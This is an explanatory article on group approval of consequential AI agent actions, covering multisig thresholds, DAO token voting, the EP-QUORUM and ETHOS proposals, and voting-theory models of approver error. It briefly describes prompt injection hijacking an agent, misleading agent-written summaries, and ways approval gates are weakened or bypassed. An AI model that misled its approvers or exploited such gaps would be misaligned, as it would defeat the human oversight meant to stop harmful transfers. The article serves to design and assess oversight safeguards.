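# Collective voting as a way to approve consequential actions by AI agents

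## Proposals for groups to approve what AI agents do

Collective approval is a proposed safeguard for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on their own. The system may prepare an important step, such as a large payment or a change to running software, but cannot take it until a group agrees. Proposals differ over who belongs to the group. Some give a vote to everyone who holds a certain digital token, others rely on a few named officials, and a few use panels of AI models. Precedents include the two signatures many companies require on a large cheque, the European Union's AI Act requirement that two people verify certain biometric matches, and the member votes that online organizations have used for about ten years to approve spending from shared funds.

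### Agents and the actions that matter

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions itself as well as giving answers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the online identity standards body the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes agents by their ability to act on decisions that a model makes while it is running. Older software follows instructions that a programmer fixed in advance. A chatbot that explains how to pay an invoice is not an agent, but the same model becomes one once someone connects it to the bank account.

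An action is consequential when its harm would be large or hard to undo. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a paper on controls at the moment of execution, lists financial operations, software releases, disclosing protected information and controlling physical devices. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) adds permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. Software needs a more precise rule than a list of examples, and the simplest is a sum of money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests requiring human review before an agent commits to a purchase or bid above a set value. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by impact and by reversibility, and one does not determine the other. A $50 payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover but matter little, while a faulty software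 release may affect every customer and still be easy to roll back.

People cannot approve everything their agents do, as South argues, because one person may have dozens of agents that make thousands of decisions a day. A marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards the best-performing adverts may set off hundreds of separate operations within seconds. When people are asked to approve each one, they begin to do so by reflex, so more requests for approval can reduce security. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* describes the same dilemma and proposes a three-stage process in which software blocks any action on a forbidden list, lets low-risk actions pass, and sends only the rest to a human. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) likewise reserves human approval for significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and wants organizations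 to audit regularly whether the oversight still works.

Human attention is the scarce resource, and a group uses more of it than one person does. Five approvers who each read a hundred proposals must do five hundred readings in total. If they skip most of them, the group provides little actual review.

### How an approval gate works

Suppose a group of people let an AI agent manage their common fund, paying bills and moving money between accounts. The agent proposes moving $2 million to an account the fund has never paid before. The new account may earn better interest, or the agent may have misread a document or followed an instruction that an attacker hid in an email (a trick known as prompt injection). An approval gate is the point at which software holds the transfer until the required people or systems, called approvers, have agreed to it.

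The agent first writes the transfer in machine-readable form, with an amount and a destination. Approvers rarely read this code. They usually rely on a description, which the agent itself may have written, so their judgment can be no better than the information in it. They then vote or sign, and the software checks whether the number of approvals meets the threshold, written k-of-n, meaning k approvals from n eligible approvers. Under a 2-of-3 threshold, the transfer can proceed once any two of the three approvers approve it.

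*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* distinguishes three results of an approval request. Approval lets the action run, and rejection ends it. If the deadline passes without a response, the organization's policy may treat this as a refusal or keep the action on hold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a cooling-off period between approval and the clearing of a transaction, so that the people responsible can still step in. *From Intent to Execution Grant* points out that an approval may cover an earlier version of an action than the one that finally runs. For example, if the agent changes the destination account after the vote, a transfer that the approvers never agreed to goes through under their names.

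A gate can let a harmful action through (a false approval) or stop a good one (a false block). Both errors matter, because a gate that refused every transfer would never allow a theft but would be useless.

### The single reviewer as a baseline

A fair test of group approval compares it with review by one accountable person, such as a treasurer who reads every transfer above a certain sum, can refuse it, and must explain the decision if the money disappears. Comparing it with no review at all would be too easy, because almost any group would do better than that.

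One question is about oversight, the ability to detect and stop a harmful action. Does the group stop more bad transfers than the treasurer would, without blocking many more good ones? The other is about accountability, the existence of identifiable people who must explain an approval and can bear consequences for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and proposes a related standard, that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. The review found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements. Accountability as defined here requires slightly more than tracing, since a list of signers does little good if nobody can question or penalize them.

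A group vote can offer protection without making anyone accountable. Among ten thousand voters, one may recognize the new account as a thief's and raise the alarm, but if nobody does, no one in particular is to blame. A lazy treasurer, by contrast, is fully answerable but offers no protection. IMDA warns that responsibility can already be spread thinly when many parties help run an agent, even without a group vote.

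### Token votes, multisigs and timelocks

Many of the mechanisms for group approval come from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals that software on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) can then carry out. According to *What is a DAO?*, the introductory page of the Ethereum blockchain project, a smart contract (a program stored on the blockchain) holds the group's money and releases it only under the group's rules, so no chief executive can spend it at will.

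In decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), votes usually come with a governance token, a tradable digital asset that carries one vote per unit. Anyone can therefore buy votes, and a holder with enough tokens to sway or decide a vote alone is known as a whale. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) treats whales as an agency problem specific to DAOs. Holders who do not want to follow every proposal can assign their votes to a delegate. In the widely used software that OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance* describes, only delegates can vote, so holders who want to cast their own votes must first delegate to themselves.

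The $2 million transfer fits the guide's example, which is also a payment from a treasury. The proposal contains the encoded transfer and a plain-language description written by the proposer. Under the guide's settings, the software fixes how many votes each account has one day after the proposal is submitted, and voting then stays open for a week. The proposal passes if more votes support than oppose it and it meets the quorum, the minimum amount of voting power that must take part, or vote yes, for the result to count. OpenZeppelin says the most common quorum is 4% of all tokens.

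Voting systems differ in which votes they count towards that 4%. OpenZeppelin's standard module counts votes in favour and abstentions. Tally's *Compound Governor*, on the voting system of the lending service Compound, describes a quorum of 4% in yes votes alone. In a DAO with 10 million tokens, the quorum is 400,000. If 250,000 votes support the transfer, 100,000 oppose it and 200,000 abstain, it passes under OpenZeppelin's count and fails under Compound's. Under either rule, a single holder with slightly more than 4% of the tokens can approve the $2 million transfer if no one else votes.

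Many DAOs use a timelock, a fixed delay between approval and execution during which people can inspect the action or stop it. OpenZeppelin recommends one so that users who disagree with a decision can leave before it takes effect. If the action is a transfer out of the common fund, leaving helps only those who can withdraw their share in time. To protect the other members' shares, someone with the power to cancel the transfer must notice the problem during the delay.

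A multisig is a simpler device. It is a shared account that acts only when a set number of key holders have signed. Some DAOs combine it with voting. According to *What is a DAO?*, 5 to 20 trusted members, most of them publicly known, may control the account that holds the money and carry out what the voters have decided. After a vote, the money moves only when enough of these members sign.

### The agent as one of the signers

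A multisig can also be used to approve an agent's actions without a token vote. *Human approval for AI agent actions*, a guide from the multisig software maker Safe, explains how to set this up. The agent becomes one of the signers, alongside humans. It prepares and signs a transaction, then places it in a queue, where the human signers can approve or execute it with a click. Safe recommends a threshold of 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7, and acknowledges that collecting signatures can take minutes or hours.

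The label 2-of-3 suggests that two parties have looked at the transfer. They have not. The agent signs whatever it proposes, so its signature adds no information about whether the proposal is sound, and in the guide's example the remaining signers are two humans. One of them suffices. In general, a k-of-n account with the agent among its signers asks for k − 1 approvals from n − 1 humans:

| Threshold on paper | Human approvals needed once the agent has signed |
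|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 of 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 of 4 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 of 6 |

Safe says that nobody can compromise the account by talking the agent into a malicious transaction, which is true in that the agent cannot move the $2 million alone. But with the 2-of-3 account, as with the treasurer, at best one human reads the transfer. Because either human can provide the second signature, an attacker who has fooled the agent needs to convince only the more trusting of the two, and the more careful one cannot block the transfer by refusing to sign. The second human is useful mainly as a spare in case someone loses a key, which is one of the reasons Safe gives for having more signers than the threshold requires. A fund that wants two people to agree should either raise the threshold or let the agent propose transfers but not sign them.

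### EP-QUORUM: named people and one exact action

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a much stricter approval rule. It is modeled on the two-person rule for controlling nuclear weapons, under which no one person, however senior, can cause the action alone. The proposal is meant to protect against an agent that an attacker has hijacked and against an approver who has been bribed or threatened.

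The document has no official standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the kind that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Schrock wrote it for one company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., and the task force has not adopted it. The version of 6 September 2026 expires in March 2027. It is still worth a close look, because it spells out what most proposals leave vague. (Schrock's "quorum" is an approval threshold, k-of-n, and has nothing to do with turnout.)

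An organization first writes a policy. For the common fund it might look like this:

| Field | What it settles | Setting for the $2 million transfer |
|---|---|---|
| `mode` | Whether any k approvers will do, or they must sign in a fixed order | any k ("threshold") |
| `required` | The number k | 2 |
| `approvers` | The people who may sign, each in a stated role | treasurer, auditor, chair |
| `distinct_humans` | Whether the same person may fill two places | true: nobody may (default) |
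| `window_sec` | The longest time between the first signature and any later one | 900 seconds (default) |
| `ordered_chain` | Whether each signature must also cover the whole of the previous one | false (default; for fixed order only) |

Each approver then signs separately on a personal device. Before the transfer runs, the executing software makes ten checks. It confirms that the policy is well formed and that every signature is genuine. Each signature must contain a digital fingerprint of this exact transfer, so an approval for a different sum or account is invalid. Every signer must be on the list in the right role. Nobody may sign twice or approve an action they initiated, and no two signatures may come from the same device key, which catches a person who has enrolled one device under two names. The software then compares the number of signatures with k, checks the order and the chain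 if the policy requires them, and checks the time window. It refuses the transfer if any check fails or if it finds a condition it does not recognize. A successful set of signatures can be used only once.

This prevents the problem that *From Intent to Execution Grant* describes, in which approvers agree to one version of an action and another runs. Schrock acknowledges that the signatures do not prove comprehension or free will, and that they offer no defence if two approvers conspire or one person controls two enrolled identities. A dishonest coordinating system could also show each approver different details of the transfer while every signature remained valid. For high-value actions, Schrock proposes that approvers sign in order and see the earlier decisions. This makes a mismatch easier to spot, but it also encourages the second approver to trust the first.

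An approver's signed denial is final for that person's own authorization and leaves lasting evidence of the dissent, but none of the ten checks tests for denials. The treasurer and the chair could therefore reach the 2-of-3 threshold after the auditor had refused, and the organization would have to decide for itself how much weight to give the auditor's objection.

Schrock also doubts that more signers mean more scrutiny. If every approver rubber-stamps requests, adding more does not help and may do harm by spreading responsibility over "a group in which no member feels decisive". Schrock therefore limits the method to rare actions with grave consequences and advises organizations to monitor how long people in each role take to sign and how often they refuse. The system should record when each approver first opened the request and when they signed. A signature three seconds after opening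 is evidence that the approver did not read the request, and the organization may discount it. These records show afterward who rubber-stamped a request, but they do not prevent it, and the timing data come from the same system that runs the approvals.

Measured against the treasurer, EP-QUORUM does well on the first half of accountability because it supplies names and evidence. Any consequences must come from an employer or a court. The case that it improves oversight rests on its design. Schrock's published tests show whether software rejects a forged, duplicated or late signature, but they do not measure whether two people catch more bad transfers than one.

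### ETHOS: a vote on which agents may operate

In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) place the vote earlier. Their scheme, ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System), is a global register of AI agents in four risk tiers. Agents in the top tier, such as those for mass surveillance, are banned. High-risk agents, such as those for medical diagnosis, court decisions and financial management, face strict oversight and audits. Workplace tools and customer service agents are moderate-risk and have lighter duties, and personal assistants need little more than self-certification.

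A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) governs the register of AI agents. Governments, developers, ethicists, auditors, civil society groups and users all vote, but their votes can carry different weights. Medical professionals' votes might count for more on questions about a medical agent, and members could gain influence through a record of reliable participation. The DAO votes on whether to admit high-risk agents, what standards to set, and whether to revoke the approval of an agent that breaks them. An approved agent holds a certificate that its owner cannot transfer or sell. Smart contracts monitor performance data from outside the blockchain and can suspend the certificate after a breach. The people who verify those data must stake tokens, which they lose if they vouch for false information.

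Under ETHOS, the agent that manages the common fund would count as high-risk, and its owner would need the DAO's approval before deploying it. The $2 million transfer itself would not go to a vote. If the transfer turned out to be theft, the automatic penalties, such as a freeze on the agent, would come after the money was gone. ETHOS could therefore supplement a treasurer or a multisig, but it does not replace either.

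Chaffer and colleagues propose a DAO because a central regulator can fall under the influence of the industry it regulates and is a single point of failure. They grant that central regulation offers clear accountability, which a large electorate puts at risk. Their plan includes mandatory insurance for agents, but insurance can compensate the fund without identifying anyone who should have stopped the loss. Weighting votes by expertise also requires somebody to decide who is an expert on what, and whoever does so holds much of the power that the scheme was meant to disperse. ETHOS is a research agenda, and nobody can yet say how such a DAO would vote because the account of its governance process contains no formula for the weights, approval threshold or turnout quorum.

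### Voting on rules instead of single actions

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more systematic defence of the move from single actions to general decisions. It applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to the development and use of AI. It identifies many stages at which people could decide collectively, beginning with whether anyone should use an AI system for a given purpose at all. Those affected could vote yes or no, or they could agree on conditions in advance, such as a maximum error rate, and vote again after testing if it is unclear whether the system has met them. Each new use of the same system would need its own authorization.

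However, Bachmann and colleagues consider complex collective procedures "typically infeasible" for a running system. They say groups should settle principles beforehand, and the system should apply them case by case. The reason is speed, since an agent acts in seconds, while Safe's signers need minutes or hours and a token vote on OpenZeppelin's settings takes more than a week. The objection is weaker for a transfer that comes up twice a year and can wait, so the choice between voting on actions and voting on rules depends heavily on how often the action occurs.

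Another advantage of rules is that theory offers good methods for choosing them. Suppose five members of the fund must set the amount above which a transfer needs human approval, and they propose $20,000, $50,000, $100,000, $250,000 and $5 million. Bachmann and colleagues point to procedures based on the median, the middle value, which here is $100,000. The member who wants almost no control gains nothing by exaggerating, because proposing $50 million instead of $5 million would leave the median unchanged. The same change would raise the average from about $1.1 million to about $10.1 million.

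But a rule of this kind only determines which transfers are held for review. It guarantees that the $2 million transfer will be held, but it cannot distinguish a legitimate new account from a thief's. Somebody still has to examine the transfer, and the fund must decide how many people should do so.

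## How many approvals to require, according to voting theory

Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians have studied how many people should share a decision. To keep their models easy to follow, the calculations here assume that every approver reads the proposal and votes honestly, though real approvers often skip the reading or vote strategically. Even under these assumptions, the right number of approvals depends on how often each person errs, how much harm the errors do and whether people tend to err on the same proposals.

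### The Condorcet jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct. Each of n voters, where n is odd, picks the correct option with the same probability p. The probability that the majority is correct is then

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (n + 1)/2 to h = n,

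where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of n. Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 voters the figure is 75.3%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

The theorem requires competence, meaning that p exceeds one half, and independence, meaning that one voter's mistake does not change the chance that any other voter makes one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares voters who meet both conditions to repeated tosses of one coin that is biased towards the truth. More tosses make a correct majority more likely.

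By the same theorem, when each voter's probability of being right, p, is below one half, every enlargement of the group makes its majority less accurate, and its accuracy approaches zero (Shapley and Grofman, 1984, *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*). If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%.

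This matters for an approval gate because an approver can be competent in general but worse than chance on one kind of case. An approver may judge most transfers correctly and still approve 60% of those a skilled thief has disguised as invoices from a known supplier. Three such approvers deciding by majority would approve 64.8% of the thief's transfers, and 101 of them would approve nearly all.

### False approvals against false blocks

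Condorcet's formula treats all errors alike, but losing $2 million to a thief is much worse than paying a supplier late. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) therefore gives each committee member two probabilities, one of approving a good project and one of approving a bad one. The group accepts a project when at least k of its n members approve. We calculate its error rates with the same kind of sum as Condorcet's, but starting at k.

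Suppose one reviewer of the common fund's transfers wrongly approves 20% of harmful ones and wrongly blocks 10% of good ones. Three independent reviewers with the same error rates would perform as follows:

| Rule | Harmful actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| 1-of-3 | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.8% | 27.1% |

When two of three signatures are required, a harmful transfer passes if exactly two reviewers err (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6%) or if all three do (0.8%). This rule makes both kinds of error less often than the lone treasurer does. Requiring all three signatures stops almost every theft but also blocks more than a quarter of legitimate payments. Requiring only one of the three stops fewer thefts than a single reviewer would, because a thief has three chances to find someone who will approve.

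Sah and Stiglitz prove that adding members without raising k always makes a committee more likely to accept a project, good or bad. A 2-of-3 multisig account has this problem when the agent is one of the signers, because only one of the two humans then needs to approve. With the error rates above, it lets through 36% of harmful transfers, nearly twice as many as the treasurer working alone. If the agent is a signer, a 3-of-5 account lets through 18.1% and a 5-of-7 account 1.7%.

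A larger group can reduce both errors if the threshold rises with it. Requiring five approvals from seven independent humans would let through 0.5% of harmful actions and block 2.6% of good ones, both lower than under 2-of-3. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best k grows with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added. With enough reviewers, any rule that requires between 20% and 90% of them to approve would make almost no errors in this example, but the time they would all spend reading is an obstacle.

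Reviewing in sequence takes fewer readings. If the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved, and the third only what the second has approved, the error rates are the same as for 3-of-3. A harmful transfer then takes 1.24 readings on average instead of three, but a good one still takes 2.71, so the saving is small when most transfers are good.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

Sah and Stiglitz combine the stakes in one number, β, which is the share of actions that are harmful times the loss from approving one, divided by the product of the share that are good and the loss from blocking one. The best number of approvals to require rises with β. If β equals 1 and members are as likely to approve a harmful action as to block a good one, a simple majority is best.

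Suppose a theft costs the fund $2 million and a wrongly blocked payment costs $10,000 in late fees and lost interest. The expected losses per 1,000 transfers, leaving out the cost of the reviewers' time, are then:

| Rule | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 50 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | $1.04 million | $4.99 million | $8.98 million |
| 1-of-3 | **$0.11 million** | $9.77 million | $19.53 million |
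| 2-of-3 | $0.30 million | **$2.36 million** | $4.43 million |
| 3-of-3 | $2.71 million | $2.84 million | **$2.98 million** |

Each of the three thresholds is best in one column, even though the reviewers are equally skilled in every column. When theft is very rare, a strict rule mostly blocks legitimate payments. When 1 transfer in 100 is harmful, replacing the treasurer's sole approval with a 2-of-3 vote saves about $2.6 million per 1,000 transfers and requires 2,000 extra readings, so it is worthwhile if each reading costs less than about $1,300.

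The switch from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 depends on how strongly a 2–1 vote indicates that a transfer is good. Reviewers approve 90% of good transfers and 20% of harmful ones, so each approval multiplies the odds that a transfer is good by 4.5. They refuse 10% of good transfers and 80% of harmful ones, so each refusal divides the odds by 8. Two approvals and one refusal multiply the odds by about 2.5, so the fund should let a 2–1 vote pass only if β is below 2.5. In the table, β is about 2 when 1 transfer in 100 is harmful, so two approvals are enough, and about 4 when 1 in 50 is, so the fund should require all three.

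By the same arithmetic, a transfer that passes 2–1 is about 36 times as likely to be harmful as one that passes 3–0. Software that reports only that a vote met the threshold hides this difference, and EP-QUORUM's checks do too because they ignore refusals. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a similar example with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. In that model only the margin matters, so an 8–6 vote is no better evidence than a 2–0 vote.

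### When approvers make the same mistake

All these figures assume that reviewers judge independently, but one misleading description can fool them all. Suppose that 10% of harmful transfers come with a description so convincing that every reviewer accepts it, while reviewers still judge the other 90% independently. A single reviewer then approves 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 28% of harmful transfers, compared with 19.4% for 2-of-3 and 10.7% for 3-of-3. Adding reviewers brings the rate closer to 10%, but no threshold can bring it below that without refusing every transfer. Unanimity still blocks 27.1% of good transfers, but now gives much less protection against harmful ones.

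Krishna Ladha showed in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) that a majority can outperform its average member even when votes are correlated, if the average correlation is low enough. But correlation limits how much extra voters can add. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the share of approvals among n voters varies by chance as much as it would among n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. This number never exceeds 1/ρ. The shared deception in the example gives votes on harmful transfers a correlation of about 0.29, so by this measure even a million approvers are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

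*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) identifies a limit that remains even if jurors never influence one another. In Condorcet's model, the facts directly affect each vote, as if every juror had investigated the crime separately. In a real trial, the facts shape a single body of evidence, which all the jurors judge. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit. The observer will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the votes were independent, the first ten would not change what the observer expects of the eleventh.

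Dietrich and List compare each juror with an ideal observer who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could, but does not know the facts. Each juror is more likely than not to agree with this observer, so as the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to reach the observer's interpretation. That interpretation can still be wrong, for example when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. The probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches but does not exceed the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

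Approvers who read only the agent's own summary of a transfer are like these jurors. Adding more of them makes the group better at interpreting the summary, but they cannot detect a false account number that looks genuine in it. Suppose 1% of transfers are harmful, and the summaries of every good transfer and a tenth of the harmful ones would convince an ideal reader. In Dietrich and List's model, even if ten million readers all approved a transfer, there would still be about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it was harmful.

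Even partial deception limits how much voting can reduce errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) models approvers whose judgments share a common component of any strength. If each member is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) as members are added. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the members' underlying scores, before each turns a score into a yes or no. If members are right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, a majority of any size is wrong at least 11.7% of the time. As ρ approaches 1, every threshold gives the same result as one member. The problem also applies to panels of AI models, since their errors often coincide.

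Li and Hai also note that unanimous approval can be weak evidence when approvers agree more closely about bad proposals than about good ones. In the running example, every reviewer accepts the cleverly disguised thefts, but each independently blocks 10% of honest transfers, so 30 reviewers would rarely all approve an honest one. If 1% of transfers are harmful, a 30–0 vote in favour would raise the chance of harm to about 2.3%.

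A separate source of information helps more than another approval based on the same summary. Suppose the fund requires two approvals, one from a person who reads the summary and one from a person who ignores it and telephones the payee. If the caller has the usual error rates, unaffected by the disguise, the pair approves 5.6% of harmful transfers and blocks 19% of good ones. Both rates are lower than when three readers must all approve. However, the caller's approval must be compulsory. If any two approvals from two readers and a caller are enough, the readers can pass every disguised theft without the caller, and the false approval rate is 19.4%, the same as with three readers under that rule.

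### Weight by skill and weight by purchase

Equal votes make sense when voters are equally good judges. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that when competence varies, adding voters no longer guarantees an improvement. Shapley and Grofman consider three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. Their majority is right 67.3% of the time, so the group would do better to let the best member decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 65%, the majority is right 71.9% of the time, which is better than the best member. A treasurer with much better judgment than the available colleagues may therefore be a better safeguard alone than on a committee with them.

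The ideal solution is to weight the votes. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability. If votes are independent and the two options are equally likely to be correct at the outset, the best weight for each voter is proportional to

log(p / (1 − p)).

A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. Shapley and Grofman apply the rule to five people with competences of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, the best individual 90%, and the weighted vote 92.7%. When the two experts agree, their choice wins, and when they disagree, the majority of the other three decides. If one option is more likely to be correct, or one error is worse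 than the other, the total weight required for approval changes while the individual weights stay the same.

Governance tokens give people voting weight according to how many they buy. The number of tokens people can afford is unrelated to log(p / (1 − p)), and thieves can buy them as easily as experts. Suppose these five people share a million tokens. One of the 60% voters owns 510,000, and the other four people own 122,500 each. The largest holder decides every vote, so the group is right 60% of the time, even though two members are right 90% of the time.

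*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) finds that a group can do well if holders vote with only part of their tokens. In this example, accuracy would return to 92.7% if the two experts cast all their tokens and the other three people cast about 22,600 each. The large holder would have to leave more than 95% of their tokens unused. This works only if people know how good their judgment is and care only about the correct result. Strnad assumes both, but a buyer who wants to rob the fund has no reason to leave tokens unused.

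### Voting power and the 51% holder

A voter's share of the votes is also a poor measure of influence. The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed counting how often a voter can change the result. A voter is critical to a winning combination of voters if the combination would lose without that voter. The Banzhaf index is the voter's share of all critical positions across every winning combination.

A teaching page from Moravian University reproduces Banzhaf's best-known case, the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York. Six districts had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest districts could pass a proposal, but one of them with all three smaller districts had at most 56 votes. The three largest districts therefore had a third of the power each, and North Hempstead had none, even though it held 21 votes, 18% of the total.

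If one person holds 51% of the tokens in a DAO and a majority decides, that holder is the only member critical to any winning combination, so the holder's index is 100%. Even if ten thousand other people read the proposal and vote, the gate has the error rates of one reviewer, 20% and 10% in the running example. The holder may also be less accountable than the treasurer, because a token holder can be anonymous and owes the other members no explanation.

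A holder with less than 51% of the tokens can still decide a vote. Suppose one holder has 40% of the tokens and wrongly supports a harmful transfer, while 600 others hold 0.1% each and reject harmful transfers 80% of the time. On average, the small holders cast 48% of all votes against the transfer and 12% in favour. With the large holder's 40%, the transfer passes by 52% to 48%. The small holders would stop it only about one time in fifty. If many of them didn't vote, an even smaller stake would be enough. Such concentration is common. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) cites research showing that the top three or four holders in each of four major DAOs could together decide almost every vote.

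The index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, as though everyone tossed a coin. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* argues that real elections do not fit this assumption. This objection affects estimates of a 10% or 20% holder's power, but the 51% holder still wins however the others vote.

### How far the models can be trusted

The models give stronger evidence against a voting rule than for one. Strnad makes this point about jury theorems, which favour group decisions by assuming that no voter is malicious and that everyone can assess their own information. A rule that fails under these favourable assumptions is unlikely to work in practice, but a rule that succeeds under them may still fail. The calculations are therefore good evidence that unanimity cannot repair a misleading summary, but weak evidence that a real 2-of-3 group would halve false approvals.

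These results also apply only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a payee's account belongs to a thief. Whether the fund should accept more risk for a higher return may depend on what its members want, in which case a vote on it cannot be right or wrong in Condorcet's sense.

Even for questions of fact, somebody must measure the error rates, and ordinary records usually contain too few harmful transfers to do this. The fund could plant harmless test transfers that look like thefts. The group would have to refuse about 300 of them in a row to establish with 95% confidence that its false approval rate was below 1%, and the result would hold only for thefts that resemble the tests.

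The formulas do not settle accountability either, because they treat three signatures the same whether the signers are officials or strangers. Sah and Stiglitz remark that important decisions tend to need more approvals, which makes each person's role less important. They give this as one reason people in seemingly powerful positions feel powerless.

Most jury models assume that a person judges equally well alone and in a group of any size. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that members of large, anonymous bodies may feel less responsible and make less effort, although a larger group can also improve discussion. A small rise in members' error rates can cancel the group's advantage. If the treasurer alone wrongly approves 20% of harmful transfers, a 2-of-3 group with independent votes is no better at stopping theft once each member wrongly approves about 29%.

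## Why voters do not read proposals, according to voting theory

Anyone who reads a proposal carefully spends their own time, while everyone in the group shares the benefit. The American economist Anthony Downs applied this idea to elections in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Studying the candidates takes hours and one vote almost never changes the result, so a citizen may do better to stay uninformed. Economists call this rational ignorance. The same reasoning applies to a token holder deciding whether to study an AI agent's proposal.

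### What one reading is worth

Suppose a DAO owns the common fund and votes on the $2 million transfer. A holder of 0.01% of the tokens would lose $200 if the money went to a thief. If 1% of such proposals are harmful, reading one saves this holder at most $2 on average, even if the holder catches every theft and their vote always decides the outcome. The same reading would save the fund up to $20,000 on average.

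| Share of tokens | Share of a $2 million loss | Most that reading one proposal saves the holder, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $200 | $2 |
| 0.25% | $5,000 | $50 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| 51% | $1,020,000 | $10,200 |

If a proposal takes an hour to read and voters value that hour at $50, a voter with less than 0.25% of the tokens has no financial reason to read it.

Even these figures are far too high for small holders, because their votes are hardly ever pivotal, meaning decisive. In a DAO of 10,000 equal holders, one vote decides the result about 0.8% of the time if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, which cuts the value of reading from $2 to less than two cents. If each of the others supports the transfer with a probability of 52%, that chance falls to about 1 in 360,000. A holder with 10% of the tokens, by contrast, decides every vote in which the other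 tokens split more evenly than about 56 to 44.

Concentrated ownership can therefore make scrutiny worthwhile for a voter when scattered ownership would not. But it also removes the independence that makes a group better than one reviewer. A 51% holder has a strong reason to read and everyone else has none, so the DAO gets one motivated reader. That reader may also profit from approving a harmful transfer, since a 51% holder who secretly owns the receiving account would bear $1.02 million of the loss and collect $2 million, for a net gain of $980,000.

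Accountability can give a treasurer who owns no tokens a reason to read proposals. If the treasurer would lose a job worth $100,000 for approving a theft, and 1 proposal in 100 is harmful, each careful reading saves the treasurer up to $1,000 on average. Delegates often have neither accountability nor a stake in the fund. A delegate who casts 5% of the votes but owns no tokens has considerable influence, yet will read only for pay, reputation or conviction.

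Money is not the only motive. If it were, hardly anyone would vote in a national election, yet millions do. Some token holders will read proposals out of curiosity or a sense of duty, and one who finds a theft can warn thousands of others. But an approval gate that relies on such people needs a way to confirm that at least one of them has read the proposal.

### Free-riding in small committees

Even on a committee of three, where each vote has a large influence, members can leave the work to one another. The economist Kaushik Mukhopadhaya showed in 2003 that this can make a larger jury less accurate than a smaller one. Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, rework the model with an example. Each juror privately decides whether to pay attention. Doing so gives a juror a 75% chance of judging the case correctly, but the effort is a burden one tenth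 as large as the benefit that juror gets from a correct verdict. Inattentive jurors abstain, the majority of the others decides, and a coin flip settles ties.

A lone juror pays attention, because doing so raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 75%. In a larger jury the effort is often wasted. If exactly one colleague is attentive, for instance, a second attentive juror adds nothing, since the two can only agree or tie. The model's symmetric equilibrium is the point at which all jurors pay attention with the same probability and none would gain by changing it. Solving the equations gives:

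| Jurors | Chance that each one pays attention | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 42% | 70.9% |
| 12 | 10% | 68.9% |

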